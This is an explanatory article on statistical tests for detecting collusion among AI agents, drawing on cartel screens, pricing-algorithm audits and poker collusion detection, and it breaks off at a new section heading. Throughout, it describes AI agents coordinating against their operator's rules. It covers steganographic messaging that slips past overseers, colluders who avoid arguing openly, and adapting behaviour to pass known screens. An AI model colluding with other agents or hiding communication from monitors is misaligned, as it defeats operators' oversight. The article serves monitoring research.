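# Detecting Collusion Among AI Agents from Transcripts and Action Logs: Statistical Tests and Their Power

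## What collusion leaves in a log, and what a test can say about it

Companies increasingly give one job to several AI agents, which are AI models that work over many steps, message each other and use tools. Collusion here means that some of the agents coordinate toward a goal that the system's operator or rules do not allow. Researchers try to detect it from the transcript, which records what the agents wrote, and the action log, which records what they did and when. Many of the methods come from economics, where competition authorities search bids and prices for signs of a cartel.

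Suppose two agents, A and B, review proposed changes to a company's software. On each change, an agent either approves or asks for more work, and the change goes live only if both approve. They review 20 close calls, which reviewers approve about half the time when nobody is colluding (the honest baseline). A and B each approve ten. If their votes were independent, they would agree on about ten of the 20 changes. They agree on 16, and all their comments read like normal engineering discussion.

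### What the monitor sees

A monitor, whether a person or a program, can read the agents' comments, their tool calls (which files each agent opened, which tests it ran), the time of each step and the final outcome. It usually cannot read a private instruction given to one agent or messages sent through an unrecorded channel, and it can never read intent. An operator who has the agents' prompts should check those first. Collusion is harder to detect when the instruction came from somewhere else or when there was no instruction.

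Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, built a benchmark around this gap. In one of its two tasks, a review board of AI agents decides whether to merge a code change with a hidden flaw, such as a password written into the code. The colluders receive a private instruction to push for approval and, if there are two or more, a private channel. In 52% of attempts, no colluder argued for approval in public before the vote. In the other task, a committee decision, the figure was 57%. The researchers then gave a classifier every agent's public position in every round. Limited to flagging 1% of honest groups, the classifier caught 36% of the code-review attempts and 5% of the committee attempts.

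Unprompted collusion may leave even less text. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) examined one environment in which agents came to collude without instructions. The agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, where an episode is one complete run of a task.

The term "secret collusion" comes from Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), who used it in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* for agents that collude through steganography, hiding messages inside innocent-looking ones. They argued that ordinary incentives can lead agents to do this. Suppose an agent's objective combines a goal, such as a high return on a portfolio, with conditions on how to reach it. Colluding helps the agent reach the goal, but it is penalized under the conditions if it is caught. If the penalty outweighs the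 gain, open collusion is worse than honest work, but hidden collusion brings the gain without the penalty. A badly specified objective is enough to create this incentive, even if no agent intends to deceive.

A monitor with a good model of normal messages can detect crude steganography, because it disturbs the statistics of the text. Perfectly secure steganography leaves those statistics unchanged, so reading the messages more carefully does not reveal it. Motwani and colleagues showed that rewording every message in transit does not rule out hidden communication either, because agents can encode information in their choice of topic as well as their phrasing. In their experiments, GPT-4 agents got a simple hidden message past an overseer about 26% of the time. The researchers judged that monitoring plus standard security would probably contain models of that generation, but GPT-4 is now several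 generations old, so that judgment is not a reliable guide today.

But a hidden message does damage only if someone acts on it. A statistical test can start with the 16 matching votes, which are in the action log however well A and B disguise a deal.

### Collusion, cooperation and acting alike

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that collusion has no universal definition but generally refers to secretive cooperation at someone else's expense. The definition above is wider and requires neither secrecy nor intent. It follows Motwani and colleagues, for whom agents collude when they coordinate in ways that depart from the rules the designer intended. Rose and colleagues add the condition that the agents must have communicated, if only by watching each other's actions. They would have preferred to require proof that the communication caused the harmful act, but that means rerunning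 an episode with a message removed, which a monitor often cannot do, so they require only correlation.

Permitted coordination differs from collusion in its goal, which the monitor has to infer. Reviewers are supposed to talk, and if A warns B about a security hole and both reject the change, the team is working as designed. *Colosseum* (2026) studies teams in which every agent is meant to cooperate but some also pursue a hidden objective.

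Agents can also act alike without coordinating. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warns that matching prices, or price changes that come at the same time, often result from normal market conditions, and gives wheat as an example. Tacit coordination falls between agreement and coincidence: rivals watch and respond to one another without ever agreeing. The Justice Department's merger guidelines treat it as harmful to competition even where it is legal. For A and B, the operator's rules determine what counts as collusion. If B copies A's published vote, that is collusion under a rule requiring independent reviews, but harmless if the rules let reviewers defer to each other.

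### False alarms and power

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a description of how the data would arise if nothing unusual were going on. The simplest null for A and B is that each approves half the time and their votes are independent. Suppose we flag any pair that agrees on at least 16 of 20 changes. Under the null, this rule would flag 0.6% of pairs by chance. This is the false-alarm rate, written α.

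Power is the share of colluding pairs that the rule flags, and it rises with how often the colluders agree. If they agree on each change with 90% probability, the rule flags 96% of pairs. At 80% the power is 63%, and at 70% it is 24%. Lowering the threshold to 14 agreements raises the power at 70% to 61%, but the rule then also flags 5.8% of honest pairs. With a fixed number of rounds, moving the threshold reduces either missed collusion or false flags only by increasing the other, but adding rounds can reduce both.

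The P value applies the same reasoning to a single result. It is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the one observed if every assumption behind the test were true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists common misreadings of it, including two that are relevant here. One is to take a small P value as proof of collusion, when a different assumption may have failed, such as the assumption that the 20 changes were close calls. The other is to take a large P value as proof that a pair did not collude. A pair that agrees on 14 changes has a P value of about 0.06, above the usual 5% cut-off, although 14 is the average result for colluders who agree 70% of the time.

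### Normal alone, odd together

Here are the votes of A and B in full.

| | B approves | B asks for more work | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A approves | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| A asks for more work | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total for B | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The totals at the edges show each agent's marginal distribution, which is how often it takes each action, ignoring the other agent. Both match the honest baseline exactly, so neither agent approved more often than an honest reviewer would. The four cells in the middle show the dependence between the agents, meaning any statistical link between their actions. Independent votes would put about five changes in each cell, so about five changes should have gone live, but eight did.

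Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved this for bidding agents in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*. If collusion changes only how the agents' bids depend on one another, and each agent's own bids are distributed as in honest competition, then any test that uses only one agent's history has power equal to its false-alarm rate. It flags colluders as often as honest bidders, however much data it has. In a simulation with perfectly coupled bidders and 20,000 rounds, a battery of single-agent tests set to a 5% false-alarm rate flagged 2% of cases, while a test on pairs of agents reached full power on the same data.

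Such collusion can be profitable. When two bidders each draw bids uniformly between 0 and 1 and the higher bid wins, the seller's expected revenue is 2/3 if they bid independently and 1/2 if they always bid the same amount. However, the theorem holds only if the colluders base each round's bids on a fresh shared signal. If the signal persists from round to round, each agent's bids start to resemble its earlier ones, and a single-agent test can detect the resemblance.

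### Shuffling the votes

A permutation test measures dependence without assuming that agents behave like coins. Write down A's 20 votes in order, with B's votes beneath them. Shuffle B's row at random, count the agreements, and repeat. Each shuffle keeps both agents at ten approvals and breaks only the link between them, so the shuffled counts show what agreement looks like without a link. Of the 184,756 ways to place B's ten approvals, 2,126 give 16 agreements or more, a P value of 1.2%. (This is higher than the 0.6% above because fixing both totals at ten makes odd numbers of agreements impossible.)

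Real logs have too many arrangements to list, so analysts draw shuffles at random. If b of w shuffles equal or exceed the observed count, *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the P value as (b + 1)/(w + 1), under certain conditions on how the shuffles are drawn. If 11 of 999 shuffles reach 16 agreements, the P value is 12/1,000. Many software packages leave out the two added 1s and can report a P value of zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) points out that this understates the P value and often raises the false-alarm rate above its stated level.

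The harder problem is that honest reviewers' votes may not be independent. If some of the 20 changes were clearly better than others, two honest reviewers would both tend to approve those, and shuffling B's votes would remove that innocent link along with any link due to collusion. Shuffling only among changes of similar quality partly solves this, if the analyst can measure quality. A threshold that holds for agents voting at random may fail for other agents that don't collude. Mohsin and Rahman therefore deliberately defined "nobody colludes" broadly, to include agents that use a private channel honestly, agents that refuse an instruction to collude, and agents that state their preference openly.

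Mistakes in building the test can also produce false evidence of coordination. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had turned a largely dormant German programming wiki into a private message board. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, took the wiki's public logs and paired edits made to the same page at around the same time. He counted the pairs that came from two different agents, then shuffled the agents' names to see what counts would arise by chance. In the first run, the code had already discarded every pair by a single agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different agents and the observed count could not have been higher. This error produced a P value of 0.0005, which looked like strong evidence of coordination.

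After Murtuza fixed this, the result reversed, and the significant pattern was agents following up their own edits. Yet the agents on the wiki were openly coordinating. A search based on the vocabulary of their posts marked 4,320 revisions, 31.6% of the total, as messages relayed between agents. The corrected test was statistically sound, but co-editing was a poor place to look for coordination.

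### Why a high AUROC can mislead

Papers on detection often summarize a detector with one number, the AUROC. This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen colluding pair a higher score than a randomly chosen honest pair, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If colluding pairs agree 70% of the time and honest pairs 50%, counting agreements over 20 rounds gives an AUROC of 0.90. Despite this high AUROC, the same detector had a power of 24% against the same colluders in the strict setting above.

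The two figures are consistent because the AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones no operator would accept. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) criticizes the use of such averages to score tests for whether a record was in a model's training data. More than half of a detector's score can come from thresholds that flag over 50% of the records that were not in the training data. The paper recommends reporting the detection rate at a low, fixed false-alarm rate. This advice also applies to agents, perhaps more strongly, because a team of ten contains 45 pairs. Even a 1% false-alarm rate per pair means nearly one false alarm for every two honest teams.

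Measured results show the same gap between AUROC and the share of attempts caught at a low false-alarm rate. On the committee task, Mohsin and Rahman tested an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, which they had trained on agents free to join the collusion or refuse. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 but caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Detectors can also rank differently on the two measures. A probe trained by an earlier published recipe had a higher AUROC than a language model that read the conversation (0.78 versus 0.67) but caught fewer attempts (6% versus 25%).

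With more than two agents, the monitor must also decide which groups to test. Ten agents form 1,013 possible groups of two or more, and Rose and colleagues know of no test that is the most powerful against all of them. Choosing a test therefore means guessing what form the collusion will take, and researchers have made different guesses.

### Five views

Researchers in cartel detection hold that outcomes alone are enough to justify an investigation, such as eight changes going live where five were due, or prices above the competitive level. Others would measure how much better the group could have done at the task with other choices (its regret), and whether A and B succeed together more often than independent agents should. A third approach, rooted in information theory, traces the influence of messages on later choices by measuring how much A's comments reduce uncertainty about B's next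 vote. Supporters of outlier analysis expect colluding groups to stand out once a monitor compares many episodes. Skeptics reply that behavior cannot distinguish collusion from shared origins, since two copies of one model may vote alike without any contact.

Researchers disagree about how much data a test needs before its result is worth acting on. They also disagree about whether findings from staged collusion, in which experimenters tell the agents to collude, carry over to cases where agents collude without being told to.

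## The view that outcomes are enough: cartel screens and audits of pricing algorithms

Economists who look for cartels rarely get to read the members' messages. They have bids, prices and sales, and many argue that these are enough to decide whom to investigate. Their best argument is that a cartel harms its customers through the prices they pay. A cartel that changes no price therefore does little damage, and one that raises prices leaves the increase in the record. The high bids look the same whether the members meet in secret, speak in code or never speak at all.

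A screen is a statistic, computed from such records, that picks out cases for closer investigation. It does not prove guilt. Recent US rulings require an express agreement between the firms, partly because judges find it hard to tell tacit collusion from the independent decisions of firms that watch their rivals (Hartline, Long and Zhang, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, 2024). An operator of AI agents, by contrast, can take two reviewers off a task on suspicion alone. The operator cares about how much collusion a screen catches and how many honest agents it flags.

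### Comparing suspects with other bidders

Much of the evidence comes from procurement auctions, in which firms submit sealed bids for a public contract and the lowest bidder gets the job at the price it bid. A cartel chooses its winner beforehand, and the other members often submit "phantom" bids, deliberately too high to win, so that the auction looks competitive.

*Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (Bajari and Ye, 2003) summarizes a test that Porter and Zona proposed in 1993 for phantom bids, which are bids not meant to win. The analyst fits one statistical model to predict which firm bids lowest and another to predict the whole ranking of bidders in the same auctions. If nobody colludes, the two models should give the same estimates apart from noise, because whatever makes a firm likely to win also makes it likely to come second rather than fifth. For example, a firm next door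 to the building site has low transport costs, so it should usually win or come close. If it keeps finishing behind distant rivals whenever it loses, its losing bids were probably not meant to win.

Researchers have also compared the bids of known cartel members with those of other firms. Bajari and Ye report that these researchers found that members bid less aggressively than outsiders and that members' bids correlated more with each other than with outsiders' bids. Prices were also higher than in a comparison group without collusion. Such comparisons need a list of suspects and a group of firms that the analyst can trust to be honest. An operator who suspects A and B, the two code reviewers, could compare them with the other reviewers, but the comparison loses power if some of the others are also colluding.

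### Two tests that need no suspects

Bajari and Ye derived two conditions that competing bidders must meet in their model, so an analyst can check all firms without first suspecting any of them.

The analyst first regresses each firm's bid on public facts about costs, such as the firm's distance from the site, its spare capacity and the government engineer's estimate for the job. The residual is the part of the bid that those facts do not explain. In the model, it reflects the firm's private cost information, which is independent of other firms' private information. The residuals of any two competing firms should therefore be uncorrelated. Cartel members who set their bids together will often have correlated residuals.

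The other condition is exchangeability, which means that costs alone should determine how a firm bids, whoever its rivals are. If a rival 10 miles from the site makes firm 2 bid lower, it should do so by the same amount whether it is firm 4 or firm 7. Cartel members tend not to compete hard against each other, so firm 2 may ignore a nearby partner while still responding to a nearby outsider. In the regression, this appears as unequal coefficients on the rivals' distances.

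The power of the correlation test depends on how tightly the partners coordinate and how often they bid in the same auction. By a standard approximation, a 5% test needs about 47 shared auctions to detect a residual correlation of 0.4 with 80% power, and about 194 to detect a correlation of 0.2.

Bajari and Ye applied both tests to 495 contracts for seal coating, a kind of road maintenance, in Minnesota and the Dakotas between 1994 and 1998. Most bidders met the conditions, but two pairs failed at least one test. Both pairs included the largest firm in the market, whose owner had received a one-year prison sentence for bid rigging in the mid-1980s.

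Bajari and Ye then asked two industry experts what profit margins were plausible, and used Bayes's theorem to compare a model in which everyone competed with models in which one of the flagged pairs colluded. The collusive models implied margins far above what the experts considered plausible, and the competitive model had a probability close to 1. If the experts were right, the flags were false alarms. Bajari and Ye did not treat any of their results as definitive proof, and they recommended the tests as a first step.

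A careful cartel can also pass both tests. Suppose every firm in the market joins and bids 1.1 times what it would have bid in honest competition. The government pays 10% too much for every contract, yet the residuals stay independent and the firms stay interchangeable, so no amount of data would give either test any power against this scheme. Bajari and Ye knew of no real cartel that had done this.

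### Steady prices and trained classifiers

Prices that hardly move can also be a sign of collusion. Firms that have agreed on a price have a reason to keep it when costs shift, because every change requires a new agreement. The variance screen of Abrantes-Metz and colleagues is based on this idea. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reports that electricity regulators routinely track a related sign, price compression. But prices also stay steady when costs do, so steady prices are weak evidence until the analyst has accounted for costs. A variance screen that examines one agent at a time has a further limitation, because Xu and colleagues prove that such tests can be unable to detect collusion.

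An analyst can train a classifier to detect collusion from many signs at once. For each auction, a program computes statistics such as the spread of the bids and how regularly the winners rotate. The classifier then learns from past cases which combinations went with collusion. Idowu and colleagues describe several studies of this kind. García Rodríguez and colleagues found in 2022 that such features reliably separated collusive from competitive auctions in data from cartel cases. The same year, Huber and colleagues showed that a model trained in one jurisdiction can work well in others. In 2023, Wallimann and colleagues added statistics for subgroups of bidders, which remain informative when only some of the bidders collude, as is likely in a team of ten agents with two colluders.

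The training labels come largely from detected cartels, so a classifier can perform well on those cartels and still miss others that hid better. Even an accurate classifier can also produce mostly false flags when few auctions are rigged. If 20 of 1,000 auctions are rigged, a classifier that is right 90% of the time on both rigged and honest auctions would catch 18 of the rigged ones and wrongly flag 98 honest ones.

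### A null that allows for hidden information

Bajari and Ye's correlation test can give a false positive if honest firms share information that the analyst lacks. They note that seal coating bidders typically get quotes from the same subcontractors and suppliers. If a supplier raises its price to everybody for one job, every honest bid on that job goes up, and the residuals correlate unless the regression accounts for the increase.

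Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, developed tests that do not depend on what firms know. The null hypothesis is that each firm chooses the bid that maximizes its expected profit in the current auction, given whatever information it has. Costs may be correlated across firms and over time, some firms may know more than others, and conditions may differ in every auction. The null mainly rules out links between auctions, such as a firm holding back today to keep capacity free for tomorrow.

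The tests grew out of an odd pattern in Japanese public works auctions, about 7,000 run by cities and 78,000 run by a national ministry. The researchers measured the gap between each bid and the lowest competing bid as a share of the maximum price the government would accept. Very few gaps were close to zero, as though the losers had deliberately bid well above the winner.

A clear margin means that the winner could have asked for more. Suppose a firm wins 25% of its auctions. Raising all its bids by 1% would bring in 1% more money per win, so if the firm is already maximizing its profit, the increase must lower its win rate to about 24.75% or less. All bids are public after the auction, so the analyst can count how many wins the firm would have lost. If it would have lost none, it could have earned more by bidding higher. This reasoning requires only that costs are not negative. A firm with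 positive costs has even more to gain from raising its bids, because it also saves the cost of any job it loses.

Under the null hypothesis, at least about 1% of a firm's wins should be by a margin of less than 1%. If wins are independent, a firm needs about 300 wins before the probability of having none that close falls to 5%. The average firm in the city data won about three auctions, so the analyst has to pool firms.

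The analyst cannot see what a firm believed about its chances in any one auction, but can estimate firms' average belief by pooling many auctions. If firms' beliefs are right on average, their errors cancel out over many auctions, and the share of auctions that a higher bid would have won approaches the average of what the firms expected. Chassang and colleagues show that this holds only if the analyst selects auctions by criteria that the firm could have checked before bidding. Selecting the auctions that the firm won would bias the result.

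Another test is whether firms would have profited from bidding lower. In the city of Tsuchiura, where earlier work had found evidence of collusion, cutting a bid by 2% would have raised the chance of winning from 22.6% to 66.2%. For a firm whose costs were 95, lowering a bid from 100 to 98 would have raised expected profit from 1.13 to 1.99. If its costs were 97.5, the same cut would have lowered its expected profit, so high costs could explain why firms did not bid lower. But high costs also make raising a bid more attractive, so the tests of higher and lower bids are stronger together. With 95% confidence, the test of higher bids alone showed that at most 87% of the Tsuchiura bids were competitive. Adding the test of lower bids and a check for ties, and assuming profit margins of at least 2.5%, reduced the limit to 40%.

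Chassang and colleagues say that their weak assumptions reduce the power of their tests. In the full city and national data, the test of higher bids alone found very little non-competitive bidding, probably because honest auctions diluted the rigged ones. Failing a test also doesn't prove collusion, since a firm can bid badly by itself. The best evidence that the pattern is linked to collusion comes from four groups of firms that Japan's competition authority implicated in bid rigging. In three of them, the missing close bids reappeared after the authority began to investigate. In the fourth, firms initially denied the charges and seem to have kept colluding for some time.

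Close auctions, where they exist, allow another test. Cartels often take turns winning or let the incumbent keep a contract, but honest incumbents may also win more often because their costs are lower. *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2021) separates the two explanations by looking only at auctions where the winning and losing bids nearly tie. Under competition, luck should decide who wins these. If an incumbent and a challenger nearly tie 100 times, the probability that the incumbent wins 70 or more by luck is about 4 in 100,000. The test rejected competition in auctions known to be collusive, but not in a comparison group more than ten times as large. A larger group gives the test more power, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain why it didn't reject competition there.

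Firms that know about a test can learn to pass it. Kawai and Nakabayashi followed firms after an intervention against bid rigging and compared them with a control group. Their test rejected competition for these firms before the intervention but not after it, even though the evidence suggested that the firms were still colluding and actively hiding it. This weakens the claim that harm always shows in the outcomes, at least for a test that looks at only one sign of collusion. An AI agent that has read about these tests, or was penalized in training whenever a screen flagged it, might adapt in the same way.

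### Algorithms that learn high prices

Pricing algorithms are a closer parallel to AI agents than human cartels are, because they can arrive at high prices without any person agreeing to anything. Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated a market in which copies of a simple learning algorithm, Q-learning, set prices against each other. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of how much each price will earn in the long run, usually picks the price with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another. Each copy's only objective was to maximize its own profit. According to Hartline and colleagues' summary, the copies learned to reach and sustain prices above the competitive level.

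A pattern of reward and punishment, which Klein also observed in 2021, kept the prices high. A seller that undercuts its rival gains customers for a while, then loses more when the rival cuts its own price in response. Ordinary price data may contain no punishments, because the threat of punishment keeps sellers from undercutting. An experimenter can expose the pattern by forcing one algorithm to cut its price for a round. A rival that retaliates and later returns to the high price is following a punishment strategy. An operator who can rerun the episode could test A and B in a similar way, by changing one of A's votes and seeing how B votes on A's next few proposals.

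Other researchers dispute how general the finding is. Abada and Lambin argued in 2023 that such prices can arise because algorithms explore too little, and den Boer and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the simulations did not show that Q-learning systematically learns collusive strategies. There is also some real-world evidence from Germany, where Assad and colleagues found that petrol prices rose substantially in places with two competing stations after both switched to algorithmic pricing.

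In 2024, Fish and colleagues extended this research to pricing agents built on large language models. Inspecting such an agent's code reveals little about how it sets prices, but an audit based on recorded prices and sales can treat it like any other seller.

### An audit based on calibrated regret

Hartline and colleagues designed such an audit. They assume that a seller is not colluding if it responds as profitably as it can to its rivals' current prices. A colluding seller keeps its price above the level that serves its immediate interest, expecting its rivals to do the same. The audit therefore measures how much profit a seller gave up by charging the prices it did.

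This is the seller's regret, measured in profit. Write p for the price in a given round, c for the seller's cost per unit, and x(p) for the share of buyers who would buy from it at that price. The seller's profit is (p − c) · x(p). Now pick a rule σ that replaces each price with another, for example "whenever you charged 0.60, charge 0.50 instead". Calibrated regret is the largest average gain from any such rule:

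regret = max over σ of the average, over all T rounds, of [(σ(p) − c) · x(σ(p)) − (p − c) · x(p)]

In the paper's example market, two sellers have costs of 0.10 and 0.20, and each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. If prices move in steps of 0.05, competition leads to prices of 0.50 and 0.55. Both sellers earn more if they charge 0.60 and 0.65 instead. At 0.60, the lower-cost seller sells to 33.9% of buyers and earns 0.169 per round. If it alone dropped its price to 0.50, it would sell to 43.9% and earn 0.1755. The difference, about 0.006 per round, is its regret, which is small but disappears under competition.

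A weaker measure compares the seller's profit only with what it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout. Hartline and colleagues show why this is not enough. Suppose one seller can recognize buyers who are willing to pay little. It charges them 0.30 and charges everybody else 0.66, the same as its rival. The seller could not have earned more with any single price, because it would have had to give up either the low price for some buyers or the high price for others. But it would have earned more by replacing only the 0.66 with 0.60, and calibrated regret includes that option.

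The audit does not treat correlated prices as suspicious. Hotels all charge more on nights when demand is high, and a seller that responds correctly to such information has no regret. If every seller has low calibrated regret, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller gains by departing from the price that a shared signal recommends. The strongest support for the view that outcomes are enough is that colluders who disguise every message still cannot all charge prices above this equilibrium and all have low regret at their true costs.

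### What a seller must record

To measure regret, an auditor needs to know how much the seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. The seller therefore has to choose its price at random in each round and record the probability it gave to each possible price, the price it drew and the quantity it sold.

The auditor then weights each sale by how unlikely the price was. If a seller charges 0.50 in one round out of ten and sells to 40% of buyers when it does, the auditor enters 0.40/0.10 = 4 for that round and 0 for the other nine. The average is 0.40, which matches the true share of buyers. With these estimates the auditor can compute the regret for any assumed cost. The true cost is usually unknown, so the auditor uses the cost within a permitted range that gives the lowest regret. The auditor then adds a margin for error, and the seller passes if the total is at most 2r, where r is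 the target level of regret.

The amount of data that guarantees a reliable result is

T = 2 · ln(2k²/α) · (k · p_max/r)² · (1/π + 1)²

where k is the number of possible prices, p_max the highest of them and π the lowest probability that the seller ever gives to a price. With this many rounds, a seller whose true regret is at most r fails with a probability of at most α. A seller whose regret is at least 2r, even at the most favorable cost, fails with a probability of at least 1 − α. So the audit has guaranteed power, which is rare among tests for collusion.

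The guarantee requires an enormous amount of data. Even with only five possible prices between 0 and 1, each with a probability of at least 5%, and with r = 0.05 and α = 5%, the formula gives about 61 million rounds. Halving r quadruples the number. That much data is always enough, and less may be enough in practice, but halving the margin for error would still take four times as much data. The burden of proof is on the seller, so even an honest seller fails the audit if it has too little data.

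Random pricing also costs the seller money. Hartline and colleagues show that any good algorithm can meet the requirement by occasionally picking a price at random. If each of five prices needs a probability of at least 1%, the seller picks at random in 5% of rounds, and its regret rises by at most 0.05 when the highest price is 1. That is about eight times the regret in the example above, so a realistic audit would have to let sellers randomize much less often and accept an even larger T.

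### When the auditor does not know the costs

The follow-up by Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, removes the requirement that sellers try every price. For a price that the seller never charges, the auditor assumes the highest sales that the data allow. Demand does not rise with price, so sales at 0.55 cannot exceed sales at 0.50. This gives the seller's pessimistic regret, the highest regret consistent with the record, and the seller passes if even this is low. An honest seller that avoids certain prices can now pass without changing its behavior. The formula for T stays the same, except that π covers only the prices the seller uses. Hartline, Wang and Zhang acknowledge that the audit still suits mainly online markets with very frequent sales.

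They also tested how much the auditor's ignorance of costs matters. In each of 100 runs, two Q-learning sellers competed for a million rounds in the market described above. In most runs, the sellers settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive level. At its true cost of 0.10, the first seller had an estimated regret of about 0.012, well above an example threshold of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.30, its estimated regret was only about 0.003, so an auditor who considered that cost plausible would have passed the seller.

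If a unit cost 0.30, the most profitable price against a rival charging 0.65 would be 0.60. An auditor who sees only prices and sales therefore cannot distinguish a colluder with low costs from an honest seller with high ones, and more data of the same kind would not help. Outcomes are enough only once someone has established the costs from other evidence. Hartline and colleagues recommend that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in the market.

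The simulation also shows how far the formal guarantee is from practice. These sellers picked one of 19 prices at random in 1% of rounds. Regret in this market cannot exceed 1, but after a million rounds the audit's margin for error would be about 150, so every seller would fail. The researchers left this margin out of their comparison with the 0.006 threshold.

The audit can also make the opposite error and fail a seller that doesn't collude but has high regret because it prices badly. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable because firms want to maximize profit and good pricing algorithms are easy to obtain.

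### Comparing whole distributions

Two other proposals use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments*, Hespanhol and Aswani (2020) argue that tests that assume perfectly optimal behavior raise too many false alarms, so their null hypothesis allows competitors to make errors. Sellers usually choose prices near the competitive equilibrium but occasionally stray far from it, and the sizes of these errors follow a known type of distribution. The regulator estimates the errors from the prices and tests whether they fit that type of distribution.

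In a simulation with two sellers and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test missed collusion with 10 observations but flagged it in every run with 20 to 500. It never flagged competing sellers. The test needed far less data than the regret audit does, but the regulator here assumes a particular form for both demand and the errors. Each scenario also had only eight runs, one at each sample size, so the results do not estimate power. Even with a true false-alarm rate of 5%, a test would flag none of eight runs with competing sellers about two-thirds of the time.

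*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the people who set up pricing algorithms rather than on the algorithms. The researchers simulated a million combinations of settings for two Q-learning sellers and found exactly one pair of settings that neither designer would want to change. That pair produced noisy prices only slightly above the competitive level. The researchers conclude that steady high prices, or regular price cycles, are a sign that the designers coordinated their settings.

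The test proposed by Carissimo and colleagues compares observed prices with simulated prices from competing and coordinated designers. They do not estimate its error rates. The usual thresholds for a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test assume independent observations, but a learning algorithm's prices depend on its earlier ones, so the true false-alarm rate could be well above the stated one. The regulator also has to know what kind of algorithm the sellers use, and Carissimo and colleagues say that not knowing this is their greatest limitation.

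### From bids to agent logs

Most of the ingredients have a counterpart in an agent log, though some fit badly.

| In a market | In an agent log | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bid or price | Vote, score or tool call | Often a yes or no, with no scale of harm |
| Cost variables, such as distance | Task inputs, such as test results | Hard to reduce text and code to a few variables |
| Rule that the lowest bid wins | Rule that turns votes into a decision | Usually known |
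| Probability of each price | Probability of each action | May require many reruns |
| Profit | Score on the assigned task | Says nothing about a hidden goal |

Bajari and Ye's correlation test is the easiest to apply to AI agents. A and B agreed on 16 of 20 changes, and agreement that high would occur only 0.6% of the time if each voted at random. Suppose, however, that ten of the changes had passed all automated tests and ten had not, and that honest reviewers approve 80% of those that passed and 20% of those that failed. Two independent reviewers would then agree on 13.6 changes on average, and on 16 or more about 18% of the time, so the test results could explain the agreement without collusion. An operator can make this adjustment more easily than a competition authority can, because the log shows which files each agent opened and which test results it saw.

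Exchangeability also applies here. If the operator rotates reviewers, A should treat similar changes the same way whether its partner is B or another reviewer. The rule about selecting cases matters just as much, because every change that went live had two approvals, and an analyst who looked only at those changes would find that A and B always agreed.

The regret audit is harder to carry over. For two possible actions with payoffs between 0 and 1, a minimum probability of 10%, r = 0.1 and α = 5%, the audit needs about 490,000 votes by its formula. To collect them, a reviewer would have to approve insecure code at random, which no operator would allow. Much of this randomness is unnecessary when the decision rule is known, because the analyst can work out from the log, as in the Japanese auctions, what would have happened if A had voted differently and B had voted the same way.

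The log does not show what that different outcome would have been worth to A. An unprofitable price is suspicious because sellers are known to want profit. A reviewer has no such stake in a merge, and if it has a hidden goal, the analyst does not know it. There is also no equivalent of a competitive price, since A and B are supposed to work together, and more approvals are not worse in the way that higher prices are. Measuring the whole group's regret against the assigned task avoids some of these problems, but the operator then needs to know which decisions were right. That was easy in Mohsin and Rahman's code-review experiment, because the researchers knew the code had a flaw. An operator could plant its own flaws and count how often A and B approve them together.

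## The view that joint conduct should be measured against the task: regret and unexplained success

An operator knows what task it gave the team even if it cannot tell what a colluding agent wants, so some researchers measure joint conduct against that task. They estimate how well honest agents would do, then look for a group that does better for itself, or agrees more often, than honest behavior can explain. Early versions of this test came from card games and exams.

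### How much one player helps another

Two poker players can collude without showing each other their cards. If one raises whenever the other does, outsiders must pay more to stay in, and the pair wins more pots. *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) looks for such play by measuring how much each player's actions help or harm everyone at the table.

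Their program uses a value function to estimate how much each player can expect to win from any point in a hand. Every action changes these estimates, and the program credits the change to the player who acted. Here are the totals for players X and Y in an example from the paper, with Z as the third player.

| | X's actions | Y's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on X | −3 | +13 |
| Effect on Y | +8 | −6 |
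| Effect on Z | −5 | −7 |

The total impact score is the sum of the four effects X and Y had on themselves and each other, which is 12. The marginal impact score measures favoritism. X helped Y by 8 and hurt Z by 5, a gap of 13. Y's gap is 20, and adding the two gives the pair a score of 33.

The researchers tested both scores on 14 poker programs, which form 91 pairs. Two pairs colluded, one of strong players and one of weak players. Each colluder weighted its partner's winnings at 90% of its own. Every possible trio played a million hands of a simplified three-player game. Both colluding pairs ranked in the top four with either score and either of two value functions. The weak pair lost money overall, so monitoring only profits would have missed it.

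The other pairs in the top four were "accidental colluders", programs that played as if whoever sat on their right, or on their left, were a partner. One such pair had a higher marginal impact score than the strong colluders. Mazrooei and colleagues therefore describe their method as a screen, not a significance test.

Both colluding pairs stayed in the top four when the researchers used only 100,000 hands per trio. But each pair sat in 12 trios, so it still played 1.2 million hands together. Few pairs of AI agents will ever produce that many comparable decisions.

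### Shared wrong answers

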